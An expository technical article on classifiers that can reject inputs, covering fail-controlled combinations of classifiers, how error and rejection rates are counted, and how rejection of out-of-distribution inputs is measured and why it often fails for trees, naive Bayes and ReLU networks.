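# Rejecting unknown inputs with fault-tolerant combinations of classifiers, and the hazard of never rejecting them

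## Classifiers that can decline to answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or classes. The input may be a photograph, or a row of numbers such as the size and duration of a network connection. The output is a label, such as a species of flower, a facial expression, "normal traffic" or "attack". A learning algorithm derives the classification rules from training data, which are examples already labeled correctly. Engineers then evaluate the classifier on a separate test set. The share of test inputs it labels correctly is its accuracy, α. The rest are misclassified, and their share is the error, ε = 1 − α.

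An ordinary classifier always produces a label. It computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. In many designs the scores are probabilities, and the classifier outputs the top class whether its probability is 0.99 or 0.51. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, describe this as best-effort behaviour. It suits a program that sorts holiday photographs much better than a critical system, where a failure can injure people or damage infrastructure and engineers have to show that the probability of failure stays below a stated limit.

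Better training lowers the error but rarely removes it. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) give three reasons in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. Two classes may overlap, so that the same measurements fit both and more data does not help. The type of model may be too simple for the real boundary between the classes. Or the input may be unlike anything in the training data. A classifier can instead abstain, an idea that researchers were already studying in 1970. A model with a reject option combines a predictor h with a rejector r. For an input x, it returns h(x) if the rejector accepts the prediction and an empty symbol ∅ if not. Hendrickx and colleagues call it ambiguity rejection when the model abstains because the classes overlap or the model fits badly, and novelty rejection when the input is too far from the training examples.

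### Wrong outputs and missing outputs

The case for preferring no answer to a wrong one comes from fault-tolerant computing, the branch of engineering that designs systems to keep working when parts of them fail. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, sort failures by the way in which a service goes wrong. In a content failure, the information that a component delivers is wrong. In a timing failure, it comes too early or too late. In a silent failure, nothing comes at all. Engineers of distributed systems have a related term, omission failure, for a component that gives no response to an input. (In the 2004 taxonomy an omission is a kind of fault, such as an operator's failure to act, so the contrast between content failures and omission failures in papers on classifiers draws on two vocabularies.)

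A content failure, in which a component outputs a wrong value, is harder to handle than a missing value. The rest of the system cannot tell a wrong value from a right one without an independent check, whereas a missing value is easy to notice, and designers can decide in advance what should happen next. Network links have long used error checks to turn corrupted messages into lost ones, which the sender can send again. The sender attaches a short code computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes the code and discards the message if the two codes differ.

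Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signaled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignaled ones. They note that the detecting mechanism can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or by not raising an alarm when it should. In work on classifiers, a rejection is a signaled failure because the classifier withholds a prediction and notifies the surrounding system. Several papers call a rejection an omission.

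In the 2004 taxonomy, a fail-controlled system fails only in the ways its specification describes, and only to an acceptable extent. The conference paper *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, 2024) applied the term to machine learning, and a longer journal article with the same title (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to combinations of several classifiers. A fail-controlled classifier is a classifier with added components. It labels each input correctly, labels it incorrectly or rejects it. Ideally, it would reject every input it would otherwise mislabel, and no others. In practice some wrong labels still get through, so the name is a little generous, and whether it fits a particular classifier depends on how many there are.

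How often a classifier declines to answer depends partly on the chosen confidence threshold. If a classifier labels a network connection as normal with probability 0.91, a check that requires 0.99 withholds the label, while one that requires 0.9 barely passes it. Khokhar and colleagues use a similar example to point out that two checks can also pass the same label with very different margins.

The use of a rejection depends on the system that receives it. A car can respond to a doubtful traffic sign by consulting GPS data, alerting the driver to take over or, if the rejection comes early enough, braking. A railway controller already treats a component that produces no output for many cycles as faulty, so repeated rejections can lead it to stop the component and enter a safe state. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its systems have to keep working without the prediction. In each case,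 somebody must have designed the fallback in advance, or the rejection only leaves the system without a prediction.

### Counting errors and rejections

A check added to a classifier accepts some of its right answers and rejects the others, and it does the same with the wrong answers. Zoppi and colleagues described this breakdown in 2023 for a classifier with a single monitor, and the later papers use it too. All the quantities are shares of the whole test set.

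| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | α_w | ε_w | 1 − φ |
| Rejected | φ_c | φ_m | φ |
| Sum | α | ε | 1 |

Here α_w is the retained accuracy and ε_w the residual error. The rejected errors, φ_m, are the rejections that do some good, and the rejected correct answers, φ_c, are the unnecessary ones. In the vocabulary of fault tolerance φ_c counts the false alarms and ε_w the unsignaled failures. Reading along the rows and columns gives three identities:

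- φ = φ_m + φ_c
- ε = ε_w + φ_m
- α = α_w + φ_c

Two ratios summarise how well the check works. The ε drop, φ_m/ε, is the share of the classifier's errors that the check rejects. The φ_m ratio, φ_m/φ, is the share of all rejections that fall on errors. Both should be as near to 1 as possible. One is of little use without the other, because a worthless check that rejects every input still has an ε drop of 1.

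In one of Khokhar and colleagues' results, a random forest, which pools the outputs of many decision trees, classifies network traffic as normal or as an attack. Some of the attacks are of kinds that were absent from its training data. A monitor checks both the input and the forest's confidence. Scaled to 1,000 inputs, the published rates give the following counts.

| | Forest right | Forest wrong | Sum |
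|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 752 | 25 | 777 |
| Rejected | 125 | 98 | 223 |
| Sum | 877 | 123 | 1,000 |

The monitor reduces the number of wrong labels reaching the rest of the system from 123 to 25. The ε drop is 98/123, or about 0.80 (the paper gives 0.793, from unrounded figures), and the φ_m ratio is 98/223, or 0.44. Of the 777 labels that get through, 752 (96.8 percent) are right, compared with 87.7 percent for the original forest. But α_w, which is a share of all inputs, including unanswered ones, falls from 0.877 to 0.752.

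Khokhar and colleagues call the φ_m ratio of 0.44 far from optimal, because more than half of the rejected answers would have been right. But 0.44 is fairly close to the highest ratio possible with 223 rejections. There are only 123 errors to catch, so at least 100 of the rejected answers must be right, and the ratio cannot exceed 123/223, or 0.55. A monitor that rejected 223 inputs at random would catch about 27 errors, and its ratio would be about 0.12, the same as the forest's error rate. The main problem is that the monitor rejects too many inputs for the number of errors there are.

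The same kind of monitor can do far better or far worse with other datasets or classifiers. On MetroPT, a dataset of air and oil leaks in a metro system, it rejected practically all of the forest's 126 errors per 1,000 inputs and only about one correct answer. On the network data, a monitor that checked only the confidence of a logistic regression classifier rejected 621 of every 1,000 inputs. This reduced the number of correct labels that got through from 755 to 362, even though the ε drop of 0.93 looks excellent.

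### The combinations

Khokhar and colleagues describe nine ways of building a fail-controlled classifier. The first five put checks on a single classifier, and the other four use several.

- Self-checking classifier: computes a trust score for each prediction as a built-in part of its own working.
- Watchdog timer: rejects when the classifier finishes suspiciously early or late.
- Input processor: checks the input and can reject before anything uses the classifier's answer.
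- Output processor: rejects when the classifier's own confidence is below a threshold.
- Safety wrapper: monitors the classifier as a whole, and in the main experiment rejects if either the input check or the output check does.
- Recovery block: tries classifiers in sequence until one gives an answer that it does not reject.
- Voting: runs classifiers in parallel and passes on an answer only if enough of them agree.
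- Weighted voting: does the same, but counts some votes for more than others.
- Stacking: feeds the answers and trust scores of several classifiers to a second-level classifier, which gives the final output.

The experiments leave out two of the nine, the watchdog timer and the self-checking classifier. A watchdog timer depends on the speed of the machine it runs on, so the results would not carry over to another machine. A self-checking classifier needs a dedicated trust score, which the common learning algorithms do not provide.

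### Where the accounting breaks down

Two of the three identities, those for ε and α, assume that the added components can only pass on the classifier's label or withhold it. Under that assumption, the retained accuracy can never exceed the original accuracy. Both the 2023 paper and the 2024 conference paper state this as a rule without exceptions, but by 2025 Khokhar and colleagues had weakened "never" to "typically".

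Stacking can correct wrong labels because its second-level classifier can output a label of its own. On the data with two classes, normal and anomalous, this classifier could learn that an input rejected by the first-level classifiers is probably an anomaly. It then replaced some wrong labels with right ones, and accuracy rose above that of the random forest used for comparison. Other combinations could in principle also correct errors. A recovery block may return the answer of its second or third classifier, and some input processors clean up a noisy image before classification, so that the classifier avoids an error it would otherwise have made. A vote has no obvious main classifier, so the experimenters have to choose one as a reference for the α and ε in the table.

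Two more terms repair the books. Let c be the share of inputs on which the reference classifier is wrong and the combination right, and s the share on which the reference is right and the combination wrong. Then:

- α_w = α − φ_c − s + c
- ε_w = ε − φ_m + s − c

When c and s are both zero, the identities for α and ε reduce to the original ones. The third identity, φ = φ_m + φ_c, holds for any c and s, because the reference classifier is either right or wrong on every rejected input. The total, α_w + ε_w + φ = 1, also holds for any c and s, because each input is still labelled correctly, labelled incorrectly or rejected.

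The papers also write the ε drop in two ways, as φ_m/ε and as (ε − ε_w)/ε, which agree only when the original identities hold. Suppose a combination corrects 60 of the forest's 123 errors, rejects 20, lets 43 through and leaves the 877 right answers unchanged. The drop is 80/123, or 0.65, when measured by the errors that remain, but 20/123, or 0.16, when measured by rejections. The first figure is the right one for judging how many wrong labels reach the rest of the system. It does not measure how often the combination declines to answer, so a combination that never rejected anything could still score well on it.

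## Unknown inputs and how their rejection is measured

An unknown input is an input of a kind absent from the training data. Researchers often call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different statistical distribution than the training data. Both terms cover at least three situations. The class may be new, as when a classifier that knows cars and trucks receives a picture of a bicycle. The class may be familiar but look different, as when the same classifier, trained on daytime pictures, receives pictures taken at night. Or an attacker may have altered the input to make the classifier err.

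*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), the source of the bicycle and night-drive examples, treats semantic shift and covariate shift as separate axes. A semantic shift introduces new categories, such as the bicycle, while a covariate shift changes other features within the same category, as in the night drive. An input can show both shifts at once, as a bicycle at night does.

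*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, places an attacker's alterations under covariate shift, alongside changes of style. This makes sense because the true class stays the same. But rejection of attacks should be measured separately, because an attacker chooses alterations for the errors they cause, while a change such as nightfall happens regardless of the classifier. Khokhar and colleagues alter some of their test photographs with the fast gradient sign method, which finds whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's error, then shifts all the values slightly in those directions. An attacker who knows about a check can also search for alterations that pass it, so a rejection rate measured with random noise is a poor guide to the rate under attack.

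A single type of shift may call for several responses. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the example of systems that keep learning while in use, where the operator may need to clean up one input, discard another and retrain on a third.

### Whether a right label exists

Three rates describe what a fail-controlled classifier does with unknown inputs. Among those inputs only, φ_u is the share it rejects, α_u the share it accepts with a right label, and ε_u the share it accepts with a wrong label. Every unknown input falls under exactly one of these headings, so

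φ_u + α_u + ε_u = 1.

How good a given φ_u is depends on whether the classifier had a right label to give.

| Unknown input | Labels the classifier can give | Right label | Highest possible α_u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a tenth flower species | Nine other species | None | 0 |
| Photograph of a known species, rotated by 90° | Nine species, including this one | That species | 1 |
| Network attack of a new kind | "Normal" and "anomaly" | "Anomaly" | 1 |

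For the tenth species, α_u = 0 because every accepted input is an error. Therefore ε_u = 1 − φ_u, so φ_u is the only measure needed. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* recommends that the model make no prediction in this situation.

For rotated photographs, however, a higher φ_u is not always better. Suppose the classifier would label 70 of 100 rotated photographs correctly. A check that rejects all 100 has φ_u = 1 but discards 70 correct labels. Rejecting only the 30 that would be labelled wrongly gives φ_u = 0.3, even though this is what a fail-controlled classifier should ideally do.

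The new attack also has a right label, but only because the labels are coarse. If the detector had to choose between "normal", "password guessing" and "flooding", an attack of some other kind would have no right label and α_u would have to be 0, even though the network records would be the same. So α_u depends on the designer's choice of labels as well as on the input, and comparing it between a detector with two labels and a classifier with nine means little.

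Khokhar and colleagues make unknown images by altering photographs of known classes, and unknown tabular data by leaving some attacks or faults out of the training data of a two-label detector. In both cases a correct label should normally exist. They nevertheless give φ_u = 1 as the ideal, which is in tension with their general aim of rejecting all errors and only errors. They justify this as a precaution, since discarding the prediction may be safer even though unknown data need not lead to a wrong label.

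Guérin, Delmas and colleagues object to judging a monitor this way in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022). A model may label some OOD inputs correctly and mislabel some ordinary ones, so they propose scoring a monitor by whether it discards the model's incorrect predictions, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. In their experiments on widely used datasets, very good OOD scores could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors by those scores did not identify the one that caught the most errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard and adds that the training data usually also contain inputs the classifier gets wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which that model is acceptably accurate. Two models trained on the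 same data have the same OOD inputs but can have different scopes.

This objection is strong against φ_u alone but much weaker against the three rates together, because ε_u counts exactly the accepted errors that Guérin and colleagues care about. The measure of combined quality in Hendrickx and colleagues' survey also helps. It is the share of inputs that the system either accepts and labels correctly or rejects when the label would have been wrong. For the tenth species, it equals φ_u. For the rotated photographs, it is 0.3 for the check that rejects everything and 1 for the check that rejects only the errors. To compute it, experimenters must record the label the classifier would have given each rejected input, because φ_u alone does not preserve that information.

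### Novelty and ambiguity

A system may reject an unknown input because two known classes fit it about equally well. This is called ambiguity rejection, and it does not prove that the system detected anything new. Ambiguity concerns P(Y|X), the probability of each label Y given the input X, while novelty concerns P(X), how probable such an input is.

Hendrickx and colleagues sort common types of model by whether they capture P(Y|X) or P(X). Logistic regression, decision trees and ordinary neural networks learn the boundary between classes, and so capture P(Y|X). They can support ambiguity rejection, but most hold no information about P(X), which is needed to recognise a novelty. Methods that learn where the training data are dense or sparse capture P(X), so they are better suited to novelty rejection. A model of the joint distribution P(X, Y) could support both kinds of rejection, but it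 is hard to estimate when inputs have many features.

When a model of P(Y|X) is used in place of a model of P(X), it can be most confident about inputs far from its training data. Suppose a logistic regression separates normal traffic from attacks by a single number x, with P(attack | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 500)/100)), and no training value exceeded 1,000. The model gives the attack label a probability of 0.73 at x = 600, 0.993 at x = 1,000, and practically 1 at x = 10,000, which is far beyond the training data.

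Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty confuse uncertainty with being out-of-distribution (OOD), and that detectors based on its internal features confuse distance in feature space with being OOD. A detector can therefore reject an ordinary photograph because it is ambiguous, or accept an object of a new class because its features lie among those of a known class. Li and colleagues conclude that some of these errors are irreducible, and that larger models and more data do not fix the mismatch between what the detectors measure and whether an input is OOD.

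For problems with two classes, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, separate the two kinds of rejection with conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels instead of one label. It tries out each label on the new input and computes how strange the labelled example would look beside the earlier ones. The p-value of a label is the share of all examples, including the new one, that look at least that strange. The label enters the output set if its p-value exceeds a chosen level, say 0.05. This gives three possible outcomes:

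- p-values of 0.60 and 0.01 leave one label in the set, and the system accepts it.
- p-values of 0.40 and 0.30 leave both labels. Neither looks strange, so the system makes an ambiguity rejection.
- p-values of 0.02 and 0.01 leave none. The input looks strange under either label, so the system makes a novelty rejection.

The method also guarantees that if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the set misses the true label with a probability of at most 0.05. An empty set always misses the true label, so at most 5 percent of known inputs can trigger a novelty rejection. But the guarantee sets no minimum for φ_u, because a new kind of input breaks the assumption of exchangeability. Whether the set is empty then depends on the measure of strangeness. If that measure uses only the classifier's confidence, the value x = 10,000 in the example above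 looks typical of an attack.

### From the overall rejection rate to φ_u

Experiments usually report φ for the whole test set. Let N be the number of test inputs, π the share of them that are unknown, and φ_k the rejection rate on the known ones. The system then rejects φ_u·π·N unknown inputs and φ_k·(1 − π)·N known inputs. Dividing the sum by N gives

φ = π·φ_u + (1 − π)·φ_k.

The last term cannot be negative, so φ ≥ π·φ_u, and therefore

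φ_u ≤ φ/π.

If 20 percent of a test set is unknown and the system rejects 1 percent of everything, it rejects at most 5 percent of the unknown inputs, even if it never rejects a known one. An input check tested by Khokhar and colleagues came close to this kind of limit. On a dataset of software errors with 8 percent unknown inputs, it rejected 6.6 percent of the test set, so φ_u could be at most 0.066/0.08, or 0.825. The measured value was 0.82, which means that nearly all the rejected inputs were unknown.

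The bound is useless when φ is at least as large as π. In the earlier example, the monitor around a random forest rejected 223 of 1,000 inputs, and 200 of the 1,000 were unknown. With those figures, φ_u could be anything from 0 to 1.

The other overall measures are not enough either. For example, a network detector might process 1,000 records, 800 of them known and 200 from new kinds of attack. On its own, it labels 750 of the known records and 160 of the unknown ones correctly, so its accuracy is 0.91. Two engineers each add a monitor to the same detector.

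| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Known, accepted with a right label | 750 | 590 |
| Known, accepted with a wrong label | 50 | 10 |
| Known, rejected | 0 | 200 |
| Unknown, accepted with a right label | 0 | 160 |
| Unknown, accepted with a wrong label | 0 | 40 |
| Unknown, rejected | 200 | 0 |
| Total accepted with a right label | 750 | 750 |
| Total accepted with a wrong label | 50 | 50 |
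| Total rejected | 200 | 200 |

Both systems have a retained accuracy of 0.75, a residual error of 0.05 and a φ of 0.20. Both monitors reject 40 of the detector's 90 errors and 160 of its 910 correct answers, so the ε drop (0.44) and the φ_m ratio (0.20) are also the same. But φ_u is 1 for monitor A and 0 for monitor B.

The difference appears when the mix of inputs changes. If half of the records belong to new attacks and all the rates stay the same, the system with monitor A passes on about 31 wrong labels per 1,000 records, and the system with monitor B passes on about 106.

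Experimenters usually choose the share of unknown inputs in a test set, but nobody knows in advance what the share will be in operation. φ_u and φ_k are therefore more useful to an engineer than φ, which anyone can recompute from them for a different π. A system with φ_u = 0.80 and φ_k = 0.07 rejects 21.6 percent of all inputs in a test set with π = 0.2, and about three quarters of those rejections are of unknown inputs. If only one input in 1,000 is unknown in operation, the same system rejects 7.1 percent, and only about 1 rejection in 90 is of an unknown input. The system is no worse, but the people who handle its rejections will see almost only familiar inputs and may well start to ignore the rejections.

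### Reading φ_u beside φ_k

A system that rejects everything has φ_u = 1. It also has φ_k = 1, and nobody would install it. A system that rejects 30 percent of its inputs at random has φ_u = φ_k = 0.3. In both cases a rejection is no evidence at all about whether the input was unknown. The odds that a rejected input is unknown are

[π/(1 − π)] × [φ_u/φ_k],

so a rejection raises the odds only to the extent that φ_u exceeds φ_k. A φ_u of 0.80 is an excellent figure beside a φ_k of 0.01 and a poor one beside 0.75.

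Most checks reject scores below a threshold, and raising the threshold can increase both rates but never lowers either. Each threshold gives one pair (φ_k, φ_u), and plotting the pairs for all thresholds gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is a popular single measure of OOD detection. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen known input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one, counting a tie as one half. The AUROC does not depend on π, which is an advantage when π is unknown.

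The AUROC does not depend on the threshold either, which is a weakness for a system in operation. Suppose one detector scores 80 percent of the unknown inputs below every known input and the other 20 percent above every known input. A second detector scores 20 percent of the known inputs below every unknown input and the other 80 percent above every unknown input. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. If the designers allow at most 1 percent of known inputs to be lost, the first detector can reject 80 percent of the unknown inputs, but the second cannot reject any. If the threshold is set below all the scores, even a detector with an AUROC of 1 rejects nothing, and φ_u is 0.

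A pair of rates at the threshold in use has the opposite limitation, because it describes the system as built but not what a different threshold would achieve. The natural compromise is to fix φ_k first, which needs only known data, and then report φ_u at that setting. However, Hendrickx and colleagues note that some rejectors offer no direct way to set the rejection rate, and that others need complete retraining for every point on the curve. A vote among a few classifiers has only a few possible settings, so its curve is a few isolated points.

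### Testing with withheld classes

To measure φ_u, experimenters need inputs that are unknown to the classifier but known to them. If they have the physical system, they can take photographs in bad weather, run the hardware at untried temperatures, write new attacks or inject software bugs. Khokhar and colleagues list these options, then turn to the more common situation in which only a dataset is available. The usual method there is to withhold classes from training. For example, experimenters train an intrusion detector on normal traffic and attacks a1, a2 and a3, and include attack a4 only in the test set. Attack a4 is new to the detector, although somebody has already recorded and labelled it.

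In their own experiments, they withheld three of six attack classes from the network data, three of nine error classes from the software data, and one of two failure classes from the metro data. Another approach is to generate unknown inputs artificially, for example by encoding real data in a compressed form, moving the encoded points away from the rest, and decoding them.

An experimenter can get a good or a poor φ_u from the same dataset by choosing which class to withhold. A class that resembles nothing else in the data is easy to recognize as new. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a benchmark that divides unseen image classes into "easy" and "hard" sets by how similar they are in meaning to the training classes.

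The next difficulty is statistical. Suppose that a system rejects none of n unknown inputs. The observed φ_u is 0, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no rejection is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit for p is the value at which this probability has fallen to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 100 trials the limit is about 0.03, and with 3,000 trials it is about 0.001. By the same reasoning, a system that rejects all of n unknown inputs has a true φ_u of at least about 1 − 3/n. Rounding can matter more than the sample size. A published rate of 0.00 may be rounded down from any value below 0.005, so 3,000 records may include as many as 14 rejections.

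The limit holds only for independent trials, so thousands of test records can make a good or bad result look more conclusive than it is. Records of the same attack are not independent samples of new attacks. If the detector classifies one record of a password-guessing attack as normal traffic, it will probably do the same with thousands of others. The 3,000 records therefore give a precise estimate only of how the system treats that one attack. An engineer wants to know how it will treat the next new attack, and for that purpose the number of trials is the number of withheld classes.

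The following model makes the point exact. Let each new class j have its own rejection rate θ_j, and let these rates vary between classes with variance τ². The experimenters withhold J classes, chosen independently, and test m records from each. Their estimate of the average rate then has the variance

τ²/J + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(J·m).

More records per class reduce the second term but not the first. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a system rejects every record from half of all new classes and none from the other half. With three withheld classes of 1,000 records each, the standard error of φ_u is 0.5/√3, or 0.29. Treating the 3,000 records as independent would give 0.009, about 32 times too small.

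The upper limit changes accordingly. Let a class count as a success if the system rejects most of its records. If no success occurs in three withheld classes, the 95 percent upper limit for the share of new classes that would be successes is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63 percent. With a single withheld class it is 95 percent, which is hardly a finding at all. (The approximation 3/n breaks down for such small n.)

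Even these limits are generous, because they assume that the withheld classes are a random draw from all possible future attacks or faults. Two of the three attacks that Khokhar and colleagues withheld from the network data are password guessing against different services, SSH and FTP. These attacks are so similar that they hardly count as two independent samples of new attacks. The same problem affects altered photographs, since ten thousand pictures rotated by 90 degrees test only one kind of alteration.

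On many datasets, withholding each class in turn and retraining each time would improve the test with little extra work. Six attack classes would give six rejection rates instead of one pooled rate, and the lowest would probably interest a safety engineer more than the average. The designer would still have to choose the threshold without looking at the withheld classes, because a class that a check has been adjusted to catch no longer counts as unknown for the test.

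### When detection is learnable

Withholding more classes gives a better estimate of φ_u, but it cannot show that a system will reject every kind of unknown input. Fang and colleagues use the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning to ask whether any learning algorithm could do this. The algorithm is trained only on labelled data from known classes, then tested on a mixture in which an unknown share π of the inputs are OOD. It should assign the OOD inputs to an extra "unknown" class and label the known inputs correctly. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's expected loss approaches the lowest loss possible with the given type of model, at a common rate for all the distributions under consideration.

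This framework covers the tenth flower species because Fang and colleagues define OOD inputs as those with labels outside the known set. It covers a new attack on a two-label detector only if the designer wants the attack rejected, and it does not directly cover the rotated photograph.

If every combination of known and unknown distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable for any model that can choose between accepting and rejecting, because the distributions can overlap. For example, some measurements might come either from normal traffic or from a new attack. Whether it is better to accept or reject them depends on the frequency π of the new attack, and training data without any such attack contain no information about π. An algorithm would have to make the right choice for every π from the same data.

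Fang and colleagues express this as a linear condition, which requires the lowest loss achievable on the mixture to equal the weighted sum of the lowest losses achievable on known and unknown inputs separately. For a detector with one known class, accepting everything produces no loss on the known inputs and rejecting everything produces none on the unknown inputs, so the weighted sum is zero. But any fixed decision is sometimes wrong on the overlapping measurements, so the lowest loss on the mixture is above zero and the condition fails.

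Even when known and unknown inputs never overlap, detection remains unlearnable if the type of model meets two fairly ordinary conditions. It must be able to reject any given input and to accept infinitely many, and it must have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. A finite VC dimension normally ensures learnability in ordinary classification, but not here. Intuitively, this is because the unknown inputs may lie anywhere outside the known ones, while a finite training sample shows only roughly where the known ones end. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for the AUROC, so the difficulty does not come from having to choose a threshold.

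For standard fully connected neural networks, they show that detection without overlap is learnable, given a suitable architecture, if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, since a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels consists of 27,648 numbers, each with a limited range of values. But this helps little because, for a single known class, their theorem requires the model to be able to represent almost every possible division of the inputs into known and unknown, and no practical network comes close to that for images.

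The positive results restrict what the unknown inputs can be. If a minimum distance separates all unknown inputs from all known ones, detection is learnable with a suitable model. Under further conditions, a simple method that measures the distance to the nearest training examples succeeds as the data grow. Fang and colleagues call this separated case far-OOD detection, and a standard benchmark for it uses handwritten digits for training and photographs of objects for testing. In near-OOD detection, the unknown inputs resemble the known ones in meaning or style, as when both come from similar collections of small photographs. In some of these tasks the known and unknown inputs may overlap, and then the impossibility results can apply. Fang and colleagues leave open the theoretical question of when near-OOD tasks are feasible, and they advise against expecting any detection algorithm to work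 universally.

Most cases that would worry an engineer are probably of the near kind. A tenth species of flower looks much like the other nine, and a competent intruder tries to look like an ordinary user. If an attack produces measurements with the same distribution as normal traffic, any check that uses only those measurements must reject both at the same rate (φ_u = φ_k), so it can reject more of the attack only by rejecting more normal traffic too.

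## How checks around a single classifier react to unknown inputs

The simplest check, an output processor, uses only the class probabilities that the classifier already computes and rejects the prediction if they are too evenly spread. It needs no training and adds almost no running time. But it can react to an unknown input only if that input changes the probabilities, and unknown inputs often do not.

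There are two common measures of spread. One is the highest probability, and a prediction fails the check if this is below a threshold. The other is the entropy of the probabilities p₁, …, p_c of the c classes,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is 0 if one class has all the probability and log₂ c if all classes are equally probable. A prediction fails if its entropy is too high. With two classes the rules are interchangeable, because the entropy always falls as the highest probability rises. Rejecting below a probability of 0.8 is then the same as rejecting above an entropy of 0.72 bits.

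With more than two classes, the highest probability and the entropy can rank predictions differently. Suppose a classifier for nine flower species gives two of them a probability of 0.5 each for one photograph, so the entropy is 1 bit. For another photograph, it gives one species 0.6 and the other eight 0.05 each. The second prediction looks safer by its highest probability, but less safe by its entropy, which has risen to 2.17 bits.

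In their 2025 experiment, Khokhar and colleagues compared each classifier's highest probability with a threshold of 0.8. They chose this value after looking at the results and the classifiers' probabilities, because it gave a reasonable number of rejections. Choosing it on separate data would have been better. The larger problem is that 0.8 means something different for each classifier. The highest probability cannot be below 0.5 with two classes but can be as low as 0.11 with nine, which leaves a much wider range of possible values below the threshold. Learning algorithms also calculate their probabilities in very different ways. The following table gives the number of rejections per 1,000 test inputs, known and unknown together, for the five classifiers of tabular data.

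| Main classifier | Network attacks | Metro failures | Software errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| XGBoost | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 1 | 50 | 58 |
| Logistic regression | 621 | 56 | 109 |

(XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the ones before it. Gaussian naive Bayes fits a bell curve to each feature in each class and treats the features as independent.)

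The output processors rejected few inputs even when there were many errors to catch. On the network data, naive Bayes mislabelled 269 of every 1,000 inputs, and its output processor rejected 1. Khokhar and colleagues conclude that designers must calibrate the threshold for each classifier. Calibration would help with logistic regression, but no threshold can help with the decision tree.

### Confidence far from the training data

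A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of comparisons, such as whether the duration is above 40 seconds, until each input ends in a leaf. Its probability for a class is the share of that class among the training examples in the leaf. With the default settings of scikit-learn, the software library used in the experiment, the tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains examples of only one class, if the data allow it. The predicted class then has probability 1, the entropy is 0, and every prediction passes every threshold. This includes predictions for unknown inputs, because every possible input ends in some leaf.

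Random forests can give low confidence more easily. A forest averages the probabilities of its trees, so if all the trees are fully grown, its confidence is the share of trees that give the winning label. The confidence of a 100-tree forest falls below 0.8 only if at least 21 trees give a different label. The trees learn from slightly different samples of the training data, so they mostly disagree near the boundaries between known classes, where a few more or fewer examples can move a split, and nothing makes them disagree far from the data.

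Every split point in a tree lies between two values that occur in the training data. If the largest training value of a feature is 1,000, every split sends an input with the value 10,000 the same way as an otherwise identical input with the value 1,000, so both reach the same leaf in every tree. The confidence of a forest or an XGBoost model therefore stays constant however far a feature's value moves beyond the training range.

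In the metro data, oil leaks were the withheld class. An input check rejected practically all of them, and the forest had mislabelled 99.6 percent of the records that this check rejected. There were only two labels, so any mislabelled leak was labelled "normal", and the forest must have given that label to roughly 99 percent of the oil leak records. The output processor around the same forest rejected only about 1 record in 1,000, so almost all of those wrong labels had a probability of at least 0.8.

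Naive Bayes fails for a different reason, which is more surprising because it does model how common each input is within each class. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal traffic, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in attacks. A value of 40 is extremely unlikely in either class. Its density is about 10⁻⁷⁵ under the attack curve and far smaller under the normal one. The classifier computes class probabilities by weighting each density by how frequent the class is, then dividing by the sum of both. The attack label gets a probability of practically 1, because the division removes the low total density that would have shown the input was unusual.

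Neural networks can behave in the same way. Many use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score of every class is a linear function of the input, sᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. The network converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so the probability of the top class, here class 1, is

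p₁ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(s₁ − sⱼ))),

where the sum covers all other classes j. Now move away from the origin in a fixed direction. After the last boundary the input stays in one region forever, and unless two slopes happen to be equal, the lead of the top score grows in proportion to the distance. The probability therefore approaches 1, as it did for the logistic regression in the previous section.

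Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf drew attention to this in their 2019 paper *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. Khokhar and colleagues quote their finding that ReLU networks "produce almost always high confidence predictions far away from the training data".

However, this argument depends on inputs being able to lie arbitrarily far from the training data. The size of a network connection has no natural upper limit, but the value of a pixel does, so a photograph can never be that far away. Altering a photograph may raise or lower the classifier's confidence, and the mathematics above does not determine which. In the 2025 experiment, the output processor rejected a fair share of the altered photographs, so its near-total failure to reject unknown tabular data does not extend to all inputs.

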